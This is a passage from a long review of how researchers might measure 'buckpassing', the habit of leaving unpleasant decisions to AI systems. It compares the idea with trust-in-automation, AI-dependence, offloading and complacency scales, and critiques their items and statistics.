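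Some of the documents suggest that clinicians could still be held responsible, which is closer to what Nyilasy and colleagues found than to risk evaporation. One warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the blame for faults in a system they do not control. In another, healthcare lawyers state that accountability ultimately rests with the clinician.

Issa and colleagues also propose a diagnostic tool, which they call preliminary. It gives an organisation or clinical unit a risk score from 0 to 5, the average of three measures:

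- **Speed:** how quickly clinicians approve the AI's recommendations, with faster approval counting as riskier.
- **Clarity:** the percentage of AI-assisted decisions for which one named person is responsible, with a lower percentage counting as riskier.
- **Confidence gap:** how much more often clinicians accept recommendations in which the AI is over 90% confident than those in which it is less than 70% confident, with a wider gap counting as riskier.

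The confidence gap has a serious weakness, because a unit that accepts every recommendation without reading it has a gap of zero, the best possible score. A careful unit could have a wide gap because it rightly trusts the AI more when the AI has good grounds for confidence. Approval speed is also ambiguous, since clinicians approve easy cases quickly.

Another problem is that the worked example gives unclear responsibility a low risk score, although by the tool's own logic it should be one of the riskier results. An imaginary unit scores 4.5 for speed, 1.5 for clarity and 4.0 for the confidence gap, which averages 3.3, or moderate to high risk. The 1.5 is meant to represent a unit in which only 30% to 40% of decisions have a named responsible person. Issa and colleagues have so far applied the tool only to invented cases, and they acknowledge that the equal weighting of the three measures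 is untested.

Even a corrected version would not measure buckpassing as a disposition. If one doctor on a ward approves everything unread and nine check carefully, the ward gets a single average score. A high score could also come from understaffing and fall when the hospital hires more doctors, even if the existing doctors' dispositions had not changed.

### Who is most likely to delegate?

The experiments on individuals also provide little evidence about dispositions. Each participant in the donation experiments could delegate only once, so if 17% of people leave a donation to an AI today, a different 17% might do so next week. The hotel bookings show that the prospect of blame makes people in general more likely to delegate, but everyone may be equally susceptible to it.

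A few results concern differences between people. Feier and colleagues found that people who dislike risk delegated more, whether to a person or to the algorithm. In the donation experiment, people who delegated agreed less with the statement "I would like to be fully responsible for the decision, whatever the outcome", which is nearly the reverse of the Melbourne item about disliking responsibility. But they answered after delegating, and may have been describing what they had just done.

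In the most informative result, Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial participants, who care more about what others receive, were more likely than selfish ones to involve ChatGPT. This makes sense if people delegate to escape discomfort, because someone who feels no guilt about keeping the money has no discomfort to escape. The result also fits the theory that defensive avoidance comes from a stressful conflict. Ruth may delegate rejections because she cares about the applicants, and a questionnaire that treats buckpassing as laziness or indifference could miss people like her.

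The games that Dvorak and colleagues used offer some evidence of consistency, because each player could delegate seven decisions. If everyone had delegated at random with a probability of 38%, the players' individual rates would still have varied by chance, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points:

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 7) ≈ 0.18

The actual standard deviation was 28 points, so some players were consistently more willing to delegate than others, at least within one sitting. These players may have been buckpassers, or they may have disliked writing justifications or trusted ChatGPT more.

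## Trust questionnaires and how trust differs from buckpassing

The players who kept leaving their decisions to ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' games may have trusted it more than the others did. Researchers could have asked them, using one of the many existing questionnaires on trust. Patton cites a 2021 review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust in automation. But trust questionnaires mostly measure what people think of a machine, and someone who wants to avoid a decision may hand it to a machine they think little of.

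### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See treat trust as a step between what people believe about a system and what they intend to do with it. These beliefs are about the system's performance (how well it has worked so far), its process (whether its method suits the task) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Daniel's trust is based on the program's performance. If he didn't know its record but had read how it weighs work samples against interviews, his trust would be based on its process.

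Lee and See list self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of switching a system on as other influences on the intention to rely on it. They do not list the wish to avoid deciding, but it would fit at the same stage, since it can make a person more inclined to use a system without changing her trust in it.

This matters because efforts to help people use automation well usually aim for calibration, which means that people's trust matches what the system can do. People misuse a system if they trust it too much and leave a useful one idle if they trust it too little. Accurate information about the system's errors should help in both cases, and it would help Daniel. It would do little for Ruth if she would leave the rejection even to a program with twice the error rate.

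In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust into three kinds. As Patton summarises them, dispositional trust is a lasting tendency to trust automation in any context; situational trust depends on the occasion, including the task, the risks and the person's mood; and learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. Daniel may always have liked machines, trust the program less for a senior post than for a junior one, and trust it more after a year of good forecasts.

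Dispositional trust, like buckpassing, is a tendency that people bring with them. It can also be fairly stable. Lee and See report a correlation of 0.56 between two tests, seven months apart, on a scale of trust in other people. But they add that a general readiness to trust matters most while a situation is still ambiguous, and less as the relationship goes on. There is no obvious reason for buckpassing to fade in the same way, because turning somebody down is no more pleasant after a year of using the program.

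### Twelve statements about one system

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes the work behind it. The researchers started from words instead of a theory, asking people to rate how closely various words were related to trust or distrust and how similar pairs of words were in meaning. They then used cluster analysis to group the words people judged to be alike, and wrote 12 statements from these groups.

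Expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires on human-robot interaction, find several faults in this procedure. The researchers tested words, but the finished scale consists of statements, and they did not report how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers also suspect that the word groups behind this standard questionnaire on trust in machines came from the ratings of trust between people.

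Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between trust and distrust and concluded that they were opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all twelve ratings.

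Two publications from 2025 tested whether that is justified. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 Americans read a description of a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or an app for medical diagnosis. Some read that the system performed well and others that it performed badly. Average trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good systems, so scores clearly depend on what people have learned about a machine. Alpha was 0.94, which for 12 items implies a mean correlation between items of about 0.57. Even so, an exploratory factor analysis produced two factors, one for the favourable statements and one for most of the unfavourable ones. One unfavourable statement loaded similarly on both.

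Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran a larger, preregistered test. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, either a chatbot or an automated vehicle, and rate their trust. In a confirmatory factor analysis, a single-factor model fitted poorly, and only a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. They recommend treating trust and distrust as two attitudes that can coexist. For example, a driver may rely on a navigation app to find the fastest route while suspecting the company of selling her location.

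The evidence for two factors is stronger than the evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Every distrust item is unfavourable and every trust item is favourable, so the second factor may partly reflect how people respond to negative statements, a problem Stefana and colleagues warn of. Either way, a middling average could come from someone with no strong opinion or from someone with both high hopes and serious suspicions.

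*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* reports evidence that the original scale skews ratings towards the positive end. Someone who averages 4.5 out of 7 could therefore have less trust than the score indicates, so the middle of the scale isn't a safe dividing line between trust and distrust either.

### Expectations of machines in general

Other scales measure what people think of machines before they meet a particular one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* used a six-item scale of propensity to trust, with items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". Alpha was 0.90 in the first study and 0.91 in the second, which had another 270 people. In the second study, propensity correlated with trust in all three systems described. In the first, it did so consistently only when the system performed well, presumably because a general liking of machines has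 little effect on trust when people read about a bad system.

Participants also reported how readily they trust other people. These scores had a significant overall correlation with trust in the system in only one of the six comparisons (three systems in each study). Readiness to trust people is evidently a poor predictor of readiness to trust a machine. The same could be true of buckpassing, in which case the Melbourne items, which refer to "others" and "people", would be poor predictors of what respondents leave to a program.

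The perfect automation schema is a more specific set of expectations. Merritt, Unnerstall, Lee and Huber introduced a scale for it in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. Some items measure high expectations ("Automated systems have 100% perfect performance"), and others measure all-or-none thinking, the view that one mistake makes a system worthless. The theory is that people with this schema lose more trust than others when a machine makes an error.

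Gibson, Capiola and colleagues found the original scale's internal consistency too low and wrote a more reliable one, but it predicted whether people found a system trustworthy, intended to rely on it and endorsed its use only about as well as the old one. They also point out that high expectations may be little more than propensity to trust. There is some doubt about the schema itself, too. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence for it.

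Still, the idea suggests a way to tell Ruth from someone who overrates machines. After the program makes an embarrassing mistake, a person who expected perfection should abandon it, while Ruth should keep using it as long as people blame the program and not her.

### The machine or the decision

The trust scales differ in scope, but their items all concern machines: whether a particular system is dependable, whether automated systems make mistakes, and whether the respondent tends to trust them. Most of the buckpassing items concern the respondent's wish not to decide. Only one, about letting better-informed people decide, mentions a quality of whoever takes over the decision.

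Trust scores and buckpassing scores should therefore change in response to different events. If the program recommended three unsuitable people in a row, Daniel's trust score should fall and his buckpassing score should stay the same. If the firm announced redundancies, buckpassing scores might rise across the firm even if nobody's opinion of the software changed.

It follows that a person can be high on one and low on the other. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

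| | Low buckpassing | High buckpassing |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Daniel lets the program choose between applicants because it has predicted better than he has. He would stop if its record got worse. | A man who dreads choosing a pension thinks an automated adviser is excellent. He lets it pick his fund and doesn't read the alternatives. |
| **Low trust** | A nurse has heard many false alarms from a monitor. She examines the patient herself before deciding what to do. | A manager thinks a staff-rating program is little better than guesswork. She lets it choose whom to dismiss so that she doesn't have to. |

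Ruth belongs in the right-hand column, but since she has no particular opinion of the program's accuracy, she falls between the two rows.

Trust cannot easily explain why the manager who doubts the program still lets it decide. It is unclear how common such people are, and nobody seems to have published a correlation between scores on trust and buckpassing scales. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, nearly 30% of participants let the AI decide about a real donation, although participants rated its ability low on average. Those who delegated may have been the ones who rated it highest.

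A person who distrusts a system but uses it anyway may not be passing the buck. The recruiters who used generative AI because their superiors called for it had another reason, as does an operator with too much to do. Patton observes that such an operator may have to depend on a system she does not trust and find the work more stressful as a result. A researcher therefore has to measure the wish to avoid deciding before placing someone in the right-hand column, rather than infer it from low trust and heavy use.

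### Willingness to defer to AI

Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, come close to measuring a general willingness to let AI decide. They define "algority" as the tendency to give algorithms the kind of authority people might otherwise give human experts. Between November 2022 and January 2024 they surveyed 610 people in Italy, starting with computer science students in Milan and reaching others through the students' contacts. More than 60% of respondents were under 26.

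Respondents answered five items on trust in automation, nine on the perfect automation schema and six on respect for authority. They then considered a series of scenarios. In one, they were falsely accused of a crime and chose who should try them. The options included a judge, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and a jury assisted by such an AI. The table gives the correlations between their answers to the scenarios and their answers to the items on trust in automation and the perfect automation schema.

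| Question | Trust in automation | Perfect automation schema |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI make fewer errors than renowned experts? | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Should AI replace human judgement? | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Would a partner chosen by a dating app suit you? | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Who should try you for a crime? | 0.18 | not significant |
| Who should decide on your mortgage? | 0.16 | 0.13, not significant |
| Do you follow the satnav or a friend's directions? | 0.16 | 0.12 |
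| Would a job chosen by a program suit you? | not significant | not significant |
| Who should interview you for a job? | not significant | not significant |

(The mortgage figure of 0.13 would be significant if all 610 people had answered, so fewer must have done so.)

All these correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that trust and the schema each account for between 1% and 7% of the differences in how people answered. Milella and Cabitza consider the effects too small to matter much in practice. The results do not support their abstract's emphasis on high-stakes scenarios "like criminal justice and job-matching". The question about a job chosen by a program had no significant correlation with either scale, and trust correlated about as strongly with following a satnav as with facing an AI in court. When the researchers divided respondents by their level of trust, the more trusting were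 slightly more willing to have AI involved in a job interview, but that is a different question from job matching.

Probably none of this is buckpassing. People can pass the buck only on decisions they would otherwise have to make themselves. The defendant, the job applicant and the mortgage applicant have no such decision to hand over, since somebody else will judge them in any case. An innocent defendant who prefers the AI presumably thinks it more likely to find out the truth. The questions about errors, dating and job offers are directly about how good AI is.

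The satnav question is the only one in which respondents make a decision of their own. One answer is to follow the device because it has just been updated and may have information about a closed road, which is Daniel's reason. Another is to circle the roundabout a couple of times in confusion, then give in and follow the device. A buckpasser might well choose the second answer, but so might anyone who is lost.

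Milella and Cabitza's scenarios therefore seem to measure something closer to trust: whether people expect AI to judge better than humans in a given matter. The weak correlations do not refute this, because the trust items concern automated systems in general, and a person can think well of machines and still not want one as a judge. Each scenario also relies on a single question, which lowers any correlation with it. To find out whether buckpassing also plays a part, the researchers would have had to include a buckpassing scale and put respondents in the position of the judge or the interviewer.

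### How closely trust and reliance go together

People's stated trust in an automated system explains little of how much they rely on it, so buckpassing could explain some of the rest. In a review, Patton collected 25 correlations between people's stated trust in a system and how much they used or followed it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in behaviour. (She gives 0.13 in one place, and weighting the correlations by the number of participants gives about 0.16, but the conclusion is the same.) The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of six people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

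Merritt, Sinha and colleagues found something similar in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, where participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants ignored both. Among those who took advice, the ones who liked the aid more than the person increasingly followed it during the first half of the task. Later in the task, whose advice people followed was not related to which adviser they liked or trusted more.

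In contrast, the statistical models in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, which included trust scores, explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. The study's design helps explain the gap. Participants rated their trust in an imaginary system and then, in the same sitting, rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Agreeing had no consequences for them, and half of them had just read that the system was poor, which would lower both ratings. These results show that trust predicts what people say they would do, which is much easier to predict than what they actually do.

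Trust may also be better at explaining when a person relies on a system than at explaining which people do. Lee and See describe an analysis of operators' behaviour over time in which an equation based on changing trust accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in reliance, partly because people tend to carry on as before. Still, Daniel may use the program more in months when he trusts it more, even if trust doesn't predict well whether he uses it more than his colleagues. For a disposition such as buckpassing, the relevant comparison is between people.

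The correlation between buckpassing scores and looking at ChatGPT's answers in Mei and colleagues' experiment was about 0.1, only slightly weaker than the average for trust. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but anyone who dismisses buckpassing as a predictor because of that figure would have to judge trust in much the same way.

Self-confidence is an important rival to both. According to Lee and See, operators tend to work manually when they have more confidence in themselves than trust in the system, and to use automation when their self-confidence is low. Patton found the same pattern in a simulated warehouse. A simple way to express it is to subtract self-confidence from trust:

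D = trust − self-confidence

Suppose a trainee rates a program at 4 out of 10 and herself at 2. Her D is +2, so she will probably hand over the decision even though she thinks poorly of the program. A colleague who gives the program 7 and himself 9 has a D of −2 and will probably decide for himself, although he trusts the program much more than she does. Either of them may be wrong about their own ability. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

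The trainee belongs in the low-trust row and delegates, just like the manager who thinks the staff-rating program is guesswork. But she may delegate only because she thinks she would decide even worse herself. Researchers could easily mistake her for a buckpasser, particularly since people with high buckpassing scores also tend to have little confidence as decision makers. It would be a clearer sign of buckpassing if a person let a program decide even though she thought she would decide better.

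Responsibility may also affect how much trust matters. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and decided when to hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, while others used the same controller but thought it was another operator. Trust was more closely related to delegation when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. When they thought it was a person, participants who believed others found them untrustworthy were also more likely to delegate.

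One explanation is that people felt they shared responsibility with a human partner but kept all of it when they used a machine. If so, a machine would be little use for passing the buck, and those who used it would mostly be people who trusted it. That may well be true of a pump controller, but it is less obvious for chatbots, since some of Tontrup and Sprigman's participants did assign responsibility to ChatGPT.

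### Does a buckpasser have to trust the program?

Someone could object that trust and buckpassing are not really separate, because nobody hands a decision to something they do not trust at all. On this view, the manager who calls the program guesswork must secretly think it is better than that, and a buckpasser is just someone who needs less trust than others do before handing over a decision.

The objection is even stronger under Lee and See's definition of trust, which concerns help in reaching one's goals. One of Ruth's goals is to avoid turning somebody down herself, and she can be quite sure that the program will help her with that. In this sense every buckpasser trusts the delegate, but then "trust" covers any reason for using anything. Trust questionnaires measure whether people find a system dependable or deceptive, not whether they find it a good excuse, so their scores would not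 reflect this kind of trust.

The objection is more plausible if it concerns a minimum of trust. People may need to believe that a program's judgement is at least respectable before they can use the program as an excuse, which would explain why a coin has less appeal. But an excuse only has to convince other people, so a manager who thinks a program is worthless can still use it if she knows her staff will accept its decision.

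A correlation between trust and buckpassing scores would not show that trust causes buckpassing, because delegating can also increase trust. Lee and See point out that people who use a system see it work and may come to trust it more. According to Patton, Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people want to trust whatever they depend on. Participants in the donation experiments also seem to have raised their opinion of the AI when doing so helped them justify leaving a decision to it. A buckpasser could therefore start with no trust in a program and report a lot of trust a month later.

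An experiment could get round this by assigning the program's record at random. Managers would first fill in the buckpassing scale. They would then learn that the program had been right in 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of past cases, and rate their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. Only afterwards would they find out that they could leave a real and unpleasant decision to it. The analysis would predict the odds that a manager delegates:

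log odds = a + b·T + c·B + d·S + e·(T × B)

T is trust, scored so that the bottom of the scale is zero, B is the buckpassing score, and S is self-confidence. The coefficient c measures how much buckpassing matters for people with no trust in the program. If c were close to zero and e were positive, buckpassing would matter only for people with some trust, and the objection would be right. If c were clearly positive, people would be passing the buck to a program they did not trust at all.

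The study would need about 780 people to detect a correlation of 0.1 with a probability of 80%, and many more to separate c from e. A smaller version could ask managers to choose between two applicants by deciding for themselves, flipping a coin or using the program that is right half the time, and so is only as accurate as the coin. If managers with high buckpassing scores knew this and still preferred the program to the coin, trust in the program's judgement could not be the reason.

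## Questionnaires on dependence on AI and how dependence differs from buckpassing

People can also leave decisions to an AI out of habit, without thinking highly of it or wanting to avoid the decision. Researchers call it AI dependence when people have come to need AI for thinking, deciding or company. Several questionnaires on this have appeared since 2024, and they come closer than other scales to measuring how much people rely on technology in general. Some of their items mention decisions, but hardly any are about wanting to avoid one, so these questionnaires can't simply be used as buckpassing scales.

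### LLM-D12

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of dependence on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Instrumental dependency is relying too much on a model for thinking and decisions, and relationship dependency is treating it as a companion. Thinking of the model they use most, respondents rate six statements for each kind on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

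The researchers surveyed 526 people in the UK and split them randomly in half. An exploratory factor analysis of one half produced two factors, instrumental and relationship dependency, and a confirmatory analysis of the other half supported them (a comparative fit index of 0.96). A single factor fitted much worse. Alpha was 0.84 for instrumental dependency and 0.91 for relationship dependency. The two factors were still strongly correlated, at about 0.71.

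The first draft had 26 items. Eight had reversed wording, so that agreeing with them meant less dependence, and seven of those eight were the only items to fail the first quality check. Yankouskaya and colleagues point out that the items they dropped resemble symptoms of internet addiction, and take this as a sign that dependence on language models is something new. The reversed wording is a simpler explanation for why these seven failed. Removing them also left the instrumental subscale without any reversed items, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on it.

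To check validity, the researchers compared the scores with trust in the model, acceptance and fear of AI, internet addiction, and need for cognition (how much people enjoy hard thinking). Together these explained 36% of the differences in instrumental dependency. Acceptance of AI was the strongest predictor (standardised coefficient 0.37), followed by internet addiction (0.31) and trust (0.18). The researchers expected the link with trust and treat it as evidence that the scale is valid. In a buckpassing scale it would be a drawback, because Daniel would score higher for trusting the program. None of the comparison measures concerned avoiding decisions.

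Even so, *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) and *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) describe Turkish and Spanish translations of the scale.

### AIDep-22

*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) divides dependence into four dimensions. Emotional dependence is using AI for reassurance, functional dependence is needing it to get work done, cognitive dependence is letting it do one's thinking, and loss of control is failing to cut down. Five experts reviewed 26 draft items, and 22 remained.

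Two samples of 400 students, all from one university in south-west China, completed the scale. The first sample's answers produced the expected four factors, and this four-factor model closely fitted the second sample's answers (comparative fit index 0.99). Alphas for the four dimensions ranged from 0.85 to 0.89.

The total score is harder to defend. Its alpha of 0.87 looks just as good, but with 22 items that requires a mean correlation between items of only 0.23. The dimensions correlate with one another at just 0.21 to 0.26, so two students with the same total may have quite different scores on the dimensions. Cortina's example of three unrelated subjects illustrates this problem. The dimensions may be more closely related in other studies. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* found the same four factors with a total alpha of 0.93, which implies a mean correlation between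 items of 0.38.

Students with higher totals tended to have less confidence in their academic abilities (a correlation of −0.46) and to use AI for a greater variety of purposes (0.48). Totals were only weakly correlated with how long students spent using AI (0.12). All these measures were self-reported.

Wu and colleagues classify a mean answer of 3.50 or more out of 5 as high dependence, and the average across both samples was 3.94. This is odd because 55% of the students used AI no more than twice a week, including 11% who never or rarely used it, and someone who rarely uses AI seems unlikely to depend on it heavily. Even the lowest average of any student, 2.41, was above "disagree". Agreeing with any of the 22 statements raises the score, so the averages may again be high partly because some students agreed with most of what they read.

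Only one of the 22 items is about decisions, and it describes being used to letting AI make judgements and decisions instead of fully trusting one's own judgement. Researchers who shorten the scale may drop that item. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, for example, uses nine adapted items on topics such as organising thoughts, losing confidence and failing to cut down, but none on letting AI decide.

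### Outsourcing and checking

Creative work is a slightly different case because people may hand over parts of it to concentrate on the rest. *Mastering delegation to artificial intelligence creative tools* (Tao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) defines cognitive outsourcing as giving tasks such as processing information and making decisions to an outside system to save effort and work more efficiently. Its scale has 30 items on five dimensions: unreliability, gullibility, irrationality, dependency and cognitive autonomy. The first three concern whether people trust and check what the AI produces.

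The dimensions came from interviews with ten people, including professors, engineers and journalists. One said that without the tools "I would probably spend much longer doing it myself". Another worried about losing design judgement. These remarks are about saving time and losing skill, and none of the interviewees quoted in the article describes using AI to avoid making a choice.

The statistical evidence for this scale is weak. Tao and colleagues ran both factor analyses on the same 279 people, so the second was not an independent test. The comparative fit index was 0.83, below the usual minimum of 0.90. They also report 24 degrees of freedom, but a five-factor model with 30 items should have about 400.

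A scale that measures how carefully people use AI might also help identify buckpassers, who would presumably have little interest in checking its output. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) describes a 13-item scale developed in six studies with 1,365 people. Five items cover checking sources and content, four cover wanting to understand how AI works, and four cover thinking about its effects on society. Total scores were fairly stable over short periods, correlating 0.70 with a retest after one week and 0.65 after two.

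In the last study, 191 adults judged whether 12 statements from a chatbot were true. Some statements came with a useful link, while others had an irrelevant link, a broken one or none. People who scored higher on the questionnaire reported checking more often and in more ways, and they judged the statements more accurately. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so the task may have influenced their answers.

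Critical thinking had a correlation of −0.01 with a separate 11-item scale of AI dependency among 376 people and 0.19 among 290, so it is not the opposite of dependence. In the second group it also correlated 0.26 with how often people used AI, which means frequent users reported checking slightly more than others. Checking is also distinct from keeping the decision for oneself. Ruth could verify every fact in the program's summary of two applicants and still leave the choice to it, while someone who never checks may just be in a hurry.

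### What the items record

The table sorts examples by what they record. Two come from Zhang, Leng and Xu's scale, published in *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* (GAI stands for generative AI).

| What the item records | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | "I use GAI more frequently" | Zhang and colleagues |
| Need | "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | Yankouskaya and colleagues |
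| Saved effort | "I replicate content generated by GAI to save time" | Zhang and colleagues |
| Loss of control | "Once I start using AI, I often find it difficult to stop" | Wu and colleagues |
| Avoidance of a decision | No clear example; the closest is "letting AI make judgments and decisions for me" | Wu and colleagues |

LLM-D12 and AIDep-22 have 34 items between them. Five mention decisions, one describes letting AI make them, and none mentions disliking responsibility or wanting someone else to choose. The item about letting AI decide attributes this to not fully trusting one's own judgement. That fits a trainee who thinks she would choose badly, but Ruth might disagree with the item because she knows which applicant she would reject.

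Of the items on dependence, "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", from LLM-D12, probably comes closest to measuring buckpassing. A buckpasser should feel uneasy when nobody else can take over the decision. But a driver whose satnav has failed may also feel uneasy, even if she doesn't mind choosing a route. The item doesn't distinguish discomfort about making the decision from discomfort about being without the tool.

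### Heavy users and rare users

Suppose an editor, Nadia, uses a chatbot forty times a day to shorten and summarise texts, but decides for herself what to publish. Ruth uses her program about six times a year, each time to avoid turning down the last applicant. If Ruth makes 200 decisions a year at work, she hands over only 3% of them, but these include every decision she dreads.

The next table shows how the two might answer the six instrumental items of LLM-D12. Their answers are invented, but the averages come from the British sample.

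| Content of the item | Average (1–6) | Nadia | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident when deciding without it | 3.31 | 3 | 2 |
| Loses track of time while using it | 3.36 | 6 | 1 |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 3.99 | 6 | 2 |
| Uses it for decisions she could make with some effort | 3.84 | 3 | 5 |
| Goes to it first for help with decisions | 3.90 | 3 | 2 |
| Uneasy when deciding without it | 2.77 | 2 | 4 |
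| **Total (6–36)** | **21.2** | **23** | **16** |

Nadia's total score is above average and Ruth's is well below it, although only Ruth hands over decisions. A researcher who used the total to find buckpassers would pick Nadia instead of Ruth. The individual items are slightly better for this purpose, since Ruth scores higher than Nadia on two of the four that mention decisions.

Data also suggest that how often people use AI is a poor guide to what they hand over. In the British sample, how often, where and how people used a model together accounted for 16% of the differences in instrumental dependency. Most participants were frequent users, so the share might be larger in the general population. Among the Chinese students, frequency of use accounted for only about 4% of the differences in cognitive dependence, which was highest in those who used AI three or four times a week and lower in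 those who used it more often. Wu and colleagues suggest that the heaviest users may come to treat AI more as a practical tool.

Dependence and buckpassing can still reinforce each other. Someone who starts by handing over awkward decisions may lose practice and come to need help with easy ones. One way to tell them apart would be to take the program away for a month. A dependent person would probably struggle, at least at first, even with decisions she doesn't mind making. Ruth would probably manage most of her work as usual and ask a colleague to choose between the last two applicants. Daniel would choose for himself, perhaps less accurately.

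### Estimating reliance from behaviour

All these questionnaires depend on people noticing how much they rely on AI and being willing to admit it. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure that doesn't. Software records a person's clicks, keystrokes and screen during a task, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then writes out the steps an average person would have needed without it. If n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without AI, the score is the share of steps saved:

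offloading score = (m − n) / m

For example, suppose a programmer takes 100 steps, ten of them with AI, and each of those ten would have taken six steps by hand. Without AI she would have needed 90 + 60 = 150 steps, so her score is 50/150, or 0.33.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the imagined steps. Twenty participants judged some of the steps written for their own work. They agreed that more than 60% were a reasonable alternative and disagreed with 15%.

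Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on automation when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher with one hour (15% versus 5%), but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.072).

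The researchers report that self-reports did not distinguish the two groups, but the self-report they compared measured how mentally demanding the task had been, not how much participants relied on AI. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 3.63 in the group with one hour and 3.56 in the group with four. Time pressure makes a task more demanding and handing work to an AI makes it less so, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Participants also estimated how much of the thinking they had done themselves, which would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not use it as one of their baselines. The study therefore does not show that people misjudge their own reliance. It also did not include a dependence questionnaire, so it can't show whether people who score high on LLM-D12 or AIDep-22 really offload more.

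Participants with higher offloading scores understood their finished programs only slightly less well (a correlation of −0.15, which could easily be chance in a group of 40). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code, but leaving out people who contradict a pattern always strengthens it. Like Nadia, these 11 people relied heavily on AI without giving up control of the work. Five of them had used it for features they did not know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over the plan.

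The score's main limitation as a measure of buckpassing is that it counts steps and gives decisions no extra weight. If Ruth reads both applications herself and then lets the program choose, she may save only one step. If choosing would also have taken her one step, she saves none, so m equals n and her score is zero. A manager who makes the choice herself and has an AI write the rejection letter would score higher.

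## How a scale about automation is built and what one for buckpassing would need

An offloading score can miss the one decision Ruth most wants to avoid, and the dependence questionnaires have few questions about why people let AI decide. A researcher who wanted to measure buckpassing towards machines would therefore have to write a new scale. The complacency potential scale is a useful model because it also measures a disposition towards automation in general. Complacency potential is the tendency to monitor automation less than the task requires. A pilot may stop checking her instruments because the autopilot has never failed. If she is just as casual about her satnav and her smoke alarm, her complacency potential is probably high.

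### The original scale

Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes the first version, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. They gave 139 undergraduates 20 statements about automated devices. One statement was that cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. A factor analysis grouped the answers under headings such as confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Another 175 undergraduates gave similar results.

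Two small experiments tested whether the scores predict behaviour. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) reports one in which 24 non-pilots did two simulated flight tasks by hand while watching for malfunctions that an automatic monitor had missed. Among participants with high complacency scores, the score correlated at −0.42 with the share of malfunctions detected. If half the participants were high scorers, that figure rests on 12 people, and the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.80 to 0.20.

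The other experiment, by Prinzel, DeVries and colleagues in 2001, had 40 students. According to Gawron, those with high complacency scores did worse at monitoring the automation, as expected, but they also did worse at a tracking task they performed by hand. The tracking result doesn't fit well with the theory that complacent people neglect the automation to concentrate on their other work. The scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The scale may have measured general inattentiveness rather than complacency.

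In 2019, the psychologist Stephanie Merritt and six colleagues published a replacement. They objected mainly to the content of the old items, which mostly concern whether devices are reliable and useful. Someone can think cash machines save time and still check every receipt. Some items also mention technology that few people still use, such as video recorders.

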